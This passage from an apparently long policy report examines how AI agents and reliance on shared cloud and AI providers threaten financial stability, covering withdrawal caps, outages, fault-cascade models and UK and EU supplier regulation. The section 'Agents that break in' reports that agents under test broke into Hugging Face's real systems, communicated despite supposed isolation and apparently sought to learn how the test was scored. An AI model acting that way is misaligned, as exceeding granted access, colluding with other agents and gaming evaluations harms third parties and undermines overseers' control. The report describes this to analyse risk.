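Limits on each customer's withdrawals would not prevent a run, however. If 200,000 customers use the same assistant and each lets it move £5,000 a day, it can take £1 billion out of the bank in a day. The bank could also cap the total that leaves through any one assistant, but this could create a magnet effect, in which withdrawals speed up as the total nears the cap.

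### Agents that break in

All these limits assume that agents use only the access they have been given. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

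METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

The Hugging Face incident weakens the assumption that a firm's agents will act separately if nobody has given them a way to communicate. If agents can pool their access, limiting each one offers little protection, so the firm has to limit what they can do together. The incident doesn't show that a bank's payment agent would behave the same way, because Hugging Face isn't a financial institution and these agents were taking a hacking test.

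Central bankers treat cyberattacks as a more immediate danger than trading agents. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that cyber risks were the Bank's top concern in November 2026. Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından küresel finans uyarısı! Üç risk aynı anda tetiklenebilir* (2026), a Turkish article on the same report, says the Bank 
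found that AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had made cyber and operational risks more prominent. The ranking makes sense because firms control how fast trading agents spread, but attackers can use agents without anyone's permission.

A cyberattack on one firm has already affected a key institution. In November 2023 criminals disabled computers at the US broker of ICBC, China's largest bank. The broker had trouble settling trades in US government bonds and temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY, a bank at the centre of that market. The broker sent some settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. The market kept working, partly because ICBC supplied the broker with the money it needed.

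An attacker inside a member's systems can also send instructions that look genuine. In February 2016, thieves used the Bangladeshi central bank's connection to SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to make 35 payments worth nearly $1 billion. Five went through, totaling $101 million. A daily cap on payments to new recipients could have reduced the loss even if nobody had spotted the fraud. The institution making the payment should enforce the cap, because an intruder who controls the sender's systems may be able to change any limit set there.

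The FSB's draft recommends familiar defences, such as separating the most valuable systems from the rest of the network and fixing known weaknesses quickly. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop its practices for the risks of the most advanced models, although some of them would help. Faridi writes in *Bank of England Warns Financial Firms to Invest* that, in its November report, the Bank told firms to keep spending on cyber defence and to manage their own use of the most capable models carefully.

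The response to an attack can itself become a coordination failure. If an attack disables one of a bank's systems, other firms may protect themselves, with good reason, by cutting their links to the bank until it shows that its systems are clean. But if they all do so at once, the bank can no longer receive payments or trade, and it may run short of cash because of a fault it could have repaired in a day. Regulators and payment systems could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what evidence a bank must provide before others reconnect to it, and by keeping one closely monitored channel open for its most urgent payments.

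## What happens when many institutions depend on one provider?

When many institutions depend on one provider, a single fault can stop all of them on the same day, even if the provider is more reliable than the systems it replaced. A fault can also leave every system running but producing wrong results, which is harder to notice. Britain and the EU now supervise some of the largest suppliers to financial firms. However, no company that mainly develops AI models is among Britain's nine designated suppliers or on the EU's list of November 2025.

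### Twenty banks and one supplier

Suppose 20 banks each run their own payment system, and each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them fail on the same day is

C(20, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* banks out of 20. Adding up the chances for *k* from 10 to 20 gives about 2 in 10¹⁵. The universe is only about 5 × 10¹² days old, so nobody should expect to see such a day.

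Now suppose all 20 banks move to one provider that fails on 0.1% of days. Each bank has a tenth as many failures as before, but all 20 banks have them on the same days, about once every three years.

| | 20 separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bank failures a year | 73 | 7.3 |
| Banks down on the worst day in a thousand | 3 | 20 |
| Chance that ten or more fail on the same day | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 |

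Whether the move is a good idea depends on how harm grows with the number of banks that are down at once. If 20 failures on one day do the same harm as 20 on separate days, the shared provider reduces average harm tenfold. But simultaneous failures can be worse, because customers of a failed bank can often pay with another bank's card unless every bank has failed. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm and 20 together do 400. The average daily harm is then 0.24 units with separate systems and 0.40 with the shared provider. A bank that looked only at its own records would still think the move had succeeded, because it would see fewer failures.

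The figure of 2 in 10¹⁵ is unrealistically low because separate systems are never fully independent. They may share an electricity grid or operating system, and a common fault on one day in 10,000 would matter far more than all the independent coincidences combined.

### Outages and shared errors

A shared error differs from an outage because the systems keep running and all make the same mistake. Suppose 20 banks use one AI model to check payments for fraud, and an update causes it to classify a certain kind of fake invoice as safe. If each bank lets through 50 more fraudulent payments a day, worth £4,000 each, the total loss is £4 million a day. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but these losses could continue until enough victims complained.

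A shared error also weakens some of the usual checks. A bank that suddenly blocks far fewer payments than its competitors will probably investigate, but if they all use the same model, none of them stands out. Backups also help less, because a second data centre running the same model protects a bank from a power cut but repeats the model's mistake.

Repairs are also harder, because restarting the system does not reverse payments that have reached settlement finality. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can substitute for prevention when a harm is irreversible, but their conclusion assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action. That assumption fails if a bank holds agents' large payments for an hour, because someone can then intercept them.

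### How faults pass between agents

A fault can spread between institutions that have no common supplier if their agents use each other's output. Suppose each agent has links to *c* others, and a faulty agent passes the fault along each link with probability *q*. The faulty agent then affects *cq* others on average, and this number is the branching ratio in Nagaraj and Lee's cascade model. The *percolation threshold* is where this ratio equals one. Above it, one fault can reach a large share of the network, however large the network is.

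With four links per agent and a 40% chance of passing on the fault, each faulty agent affects 1.6 others. In a large network with random links, a fault that takes hold eventually reaches a share *S* of the agents, where

*S* = 1 − exp(−1.6*S*),

which gives about 64%. If half the agents run a different model that the fault can't enter, the ratio drops to 0.8 and the fault dies out after about five agents. This is why variety reduces spread.

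Variety works less well if agents can also persuade each other. A compromised agent might convince another to make a bad payment even though the two run different software. Nagaraj and Lee add the two routes together, so if each faulty agent persuades 0.3 others on average, the total rises from 0.8 to 1.1, which is above the threshold again. If each faulty agent persuades more than one other on average, cutting the technical links can't stop the spread.

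Staying below the threshold doesn't protect against a fault in something every agent uses, because the fault reaches them all without having to spread from one to another. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this common exposure sets a minimum for losses in the worst cases, and that this minimum doesn't fall as the number of agents grows. In the earlier example, increasing the number of separate systems from 20 to 2,000 reduces the proportion that fail on the worst day in a thousand from 15% to under 2% (about 35 systems). If all the banks depend on one provider, that proportion is 100% however many banks there are.

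Giving agents different instructions, tools or permissions may keep a fault from spreading between them, but the model they share can still fail for all of them at once. To reduce that risk, either some institutions have to stop depending on the model, or all of them have to block it from taking the harmful action. If half the banks switch to a model with unrelated faults, a fault in one model can take down only half of them. But it is hard to know whether two models' faults are unrelated, and the prediction-market study of AI forecasters suggests that buying from different companies may not ensure that they are.

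A shared provider also attracts attackers. Suppose an attack on one model costs £5 million to develop and earns £200,000 from each bank that uses the model. The attacker would lose £1 million if 20 banks used it, but make £3 million if 40 did. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the common risk can grow as more institutions join if the attacker's gains rise with their number and the attacker's costs don't.

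### What recent outages stopped

The outages so far have involved ordinary computing rather than AI agents, and they lasted hours.

| Date | Provider and cause | Duration | Financial services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike, faulty security update | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, but repairs took days | Several banks, and the London Stock Exchange's news service |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon, fault in a US region | About 15 hours | Lloyds, Halifax, Coinbase and Robinhood |
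| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft, configuration error | About 8 hours | NatWest's website |
| 20 October 2026 | Google, power failure in London | About 6 hours | Revolut, Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC |

Mint's *Google Cloud services recover after London data centre power outage disrupts Revolut* says that the Google outage began at 06:08 GMT and that most services were back by 12:10. The outage disrupted cash withdrawals, transfers and card top-ups at Revolut, and some Lloyds and HSBC customers had trouble accessing their accounts. RTTNews' *Google Cloud Restores UK Services After Power Outage Disrupts Banks* (2026) adds that some Revolut card payments failed.

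The power failed in only one zone of the London region. Cloud companies divide regions into zones so that customers can keep running in one when another fails. But services elsewhere in the region also had errors and network problems, according to IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026). A bank that had spread its systems over several zones could therefore still have had difficulties.

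IBTimes UK also describes a customer who couldn't see a transfer from a relative and whose banking app showed no pending incoming payment. A person in that position would probably wait or phone. An AI agent lacking the same information might ask the sender to pay again, and the sender's agent might do so.

In November 2026 the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason for financial firms not to rely on one provider of critical software. Milliken and Seers, who report this, don't say which outages the Bank meant. The Google outage was presumably the one on 20 October. The Microsoft outage was probably more recent than the one in the table, which was over a year old by then.

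None of these outages caused a bank to fail. A longer one could do more damage, because a bank that can't send or receive payments may run short of cash. In a Bank of England speech, Liz Oakes explained that an operational failure can spread through such shortages, direct technical links, or a loss of confidence.

### Supervising the suppliers

Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left the banks to supervise their suppliers. In October 2021 the Financial Policy Committee said this was no longer enough for cloud computing and called for powers to designate some suppliers as critical (Insurance Journal, 2021). Parliament created the powers in 2023, and the detailed rules came into force in January 2025, but they applied to no suppliers for the next 18 months.

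In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on. In April its chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the designation powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to CNA (2026). The minister, Lucy Rigby, replied that the government expected to make its first decisions that year.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026)). The second group sells more specialised services, such as BlackRock's investment platform Aladdin and Form3's payment processing.

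Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA supervise them jointly. The regulators can demand information and make rules for these suppliers, but only for services that the financial system depends on (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and planning for failures (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026).

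The regulators had supervised Google Cloud for just over three months when its London power supply failed. That is too short a time to judge the regime, and supervision can't prevent every power cut. A better test would be whether Google learns why a fault in one zone disrupted others, and whether the regulators make it fix the cause.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave a critical one. The EU's financial supervisory authorities used these registers to identify 19 critical suppliers, which they named on 18 November 2025. The list includes IBM, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and five of the groups that Britain later designated: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg.

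EU supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. They can impose daily fines on a supplier that withholds information, but not on one that rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of a supplier. This threat is weakest against the largest suppliers, because cutting them off would cause much of the disruption the law is meant to prevent. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still described "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" a year after the list appeared.

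### Are AI developers covered?

Neither regime's list included OpenAI or Anthropic. Some designated companies sell AI models, and Google also develops its own, but designation covers particular services and doesn't automatically extend to every model a company sells. If a bank uses Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, for instance, the regulators can examine whether the cloud keeps running, but they may have no direct power over a mistake Anthropic makes when updating the model. The EU's AI Act separately imposes safety duties on developers of powerful models, but it isn't designed to keep banks running if a model fails.

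There is a reasonable case for waiting to designate AI firms. The British test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten financial stability, and few firms let AI agents execute trades or start payments. The Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows (Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)). Adding them should take much less time than designating the cloud companies did, because the law now exists. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) reports that in October the government asked the FPC to monitor the regime and the financial system's dependence on outside suppliers.

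The Bank's concern already extends beyond the designated companies. A summary of its July *Financial Stability Report* by the trade association UK Finance (2026) lists AI developers among the suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once, and also mentions precautionary shutdowns. A developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model might withdraw it the same day and keep it offline for weeks, whereas power cuts usually last only hours. Banks that rely on the model would need another way to do the work, even without a technical failure.

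### Could one bank stand in for another?

In June 2026 Breeden said the Bank of England was considering whether banks need "enhanced recovery" for their core systems, which would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as CNA reported. By October, supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank keeps a second system entirely separate from its main one (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026)). Breeden said banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out.

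If a bank's systems don't respond, Visa or Mastercard can already approve small purchases on its behalf, within limits the bank has set. In the United States, banks that belong to the Sheltered Harbor scheme store customers' account data in a protected vault every night. The data is in a common format, so another system can read it if a bank's own systems fail.

Replacing a whole bank is much harder. Suppose Bank A fails at 10 a.m. and Bank B takes over its 10 million customers with last night's records. A customer who emptied her account at 9 a.m. still appears to have money. If B lets everyone withdraw £100 a day and 2% of customers withdraw money they no longer have, the loss is

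10,000,000 × 2% × £100 = £20 million a day.

That is probably tolerable for a day or two if Bank A or the government guarantees it. But a £100 limit won't cover a business's wages or a house purchase, and a higher limit would increase the loss. Copying the records more often would reduce the loss, but any copy made after an attacker has altered the records will contain the alterations.

Bank B would also need cash. If all 10 million of Bank A's customers withdrew £100 each, B would have to pay out £1 billion while A's money sat in A's own account at the central bank. The central bank would need authority to let B use that money, or would have to lend to B. B would also have to identify customers it has never met, just when criminals would be likely to impersonate them. Lawyers would have to settle in advance who may see the customers' data and who pays for mistakes.

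Moving customers to another system can go badly even with years of preparation. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about 5 million customers to a new platform. The data arrived, but the platform didn't work properly. Many customers couldn't use their accounts, and services didn't fully return to normal until December. A stand-in bank would have only hours to do something similar, so it would have to rehearse regularly and limit itself to a few services, such as showing balances, paying out small amounts of cash and making the most urgent payments.

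A bank can rescue another only if it is still working itself. If both banks depend on the provider that has failed, neither can help the other, so supervisors would have to pair banks that use different providers.

### Is a second supplier worth the money?

A bank can also prepare for a failure by keeping a second supplier. The benefit depends mostly on whether the switch between the two works. Suppose each supplier is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other.

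| Arrangement | Average downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 8.8 hours |
| Two suppliers, and the switch always works | About 30 seconds |
| Two suppliers, and the switch fails one time in ten | 53 minutes |
| The same, plus a shared component that is down 0.02% of the time | 2.6 hours |

A second supplier that isn't a backup may make outages more frequent. Lloyds had problems during both the Amazon outage of 2025 and the Google outage of 2026. If a bank runs its app on one cloud and its payments on another, either failure will disrupt some of its services.

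In the third row, the second supplier saves nearly 8 hours of downtime a year. If an hour of downtime costs the bank £1 million, the bank shouldn't pay more than about £8 million a year for the second supplier. But suppose the supplier costs £15 million a year, and each hour of downtime also costs the bank's customers and other banks £1.5 million. The total benefit is then about £20 million a year, so the spending is worthwhile for the country but not for the bank. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, institutions also spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger for those whose failure would affect more of the others. This is a good argument for requiring key institutions to have more protection than they would choose to buy.

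Many banks have decided not to pay for the ability to switch between clouds. The Stack's *Bank of England warns AI could exacerbate concentration risk* says technology chiefs no longer regard it as a must, because whole regions so rarely fail. The payments company Form3 instead runs on several clouds at once, which it says keeps payments moving when one has problems. Using them all every day also shows whether each one works, whereas a bank may discover only in an emergency that its unused backup doesn't work.

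Backups can fail because too many firms need them at once. Suppose three cloud providers each serve a third of the banks. If one fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, each of those two must handle 50% more work. This could be a particular problem for AI models, which run on expensive chips that companies are reluctant to leave idle.

Replacing one AI model with another is harder than renting the same kind of computer from a different provider. The second model may respond differently to a bank's instructions, so the bank has to test both. It could send 5% of its routine work to the second model every day, which would reveal problems early but would mean paying for two systems.

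For many tasks, a simple backup may be good enough. If the model that checks payments for fraud stops working, the bank could let through payments below £100 to people the customer has paid before, and hold the rest for staff to check. The delays would frustrate customers, but most everyday payments would go through, and the bank wouldn't need a second AI model. The fixed rule also can't repeat the model's mistakes, although the bank must notice a shared error before it can switch to the rule.
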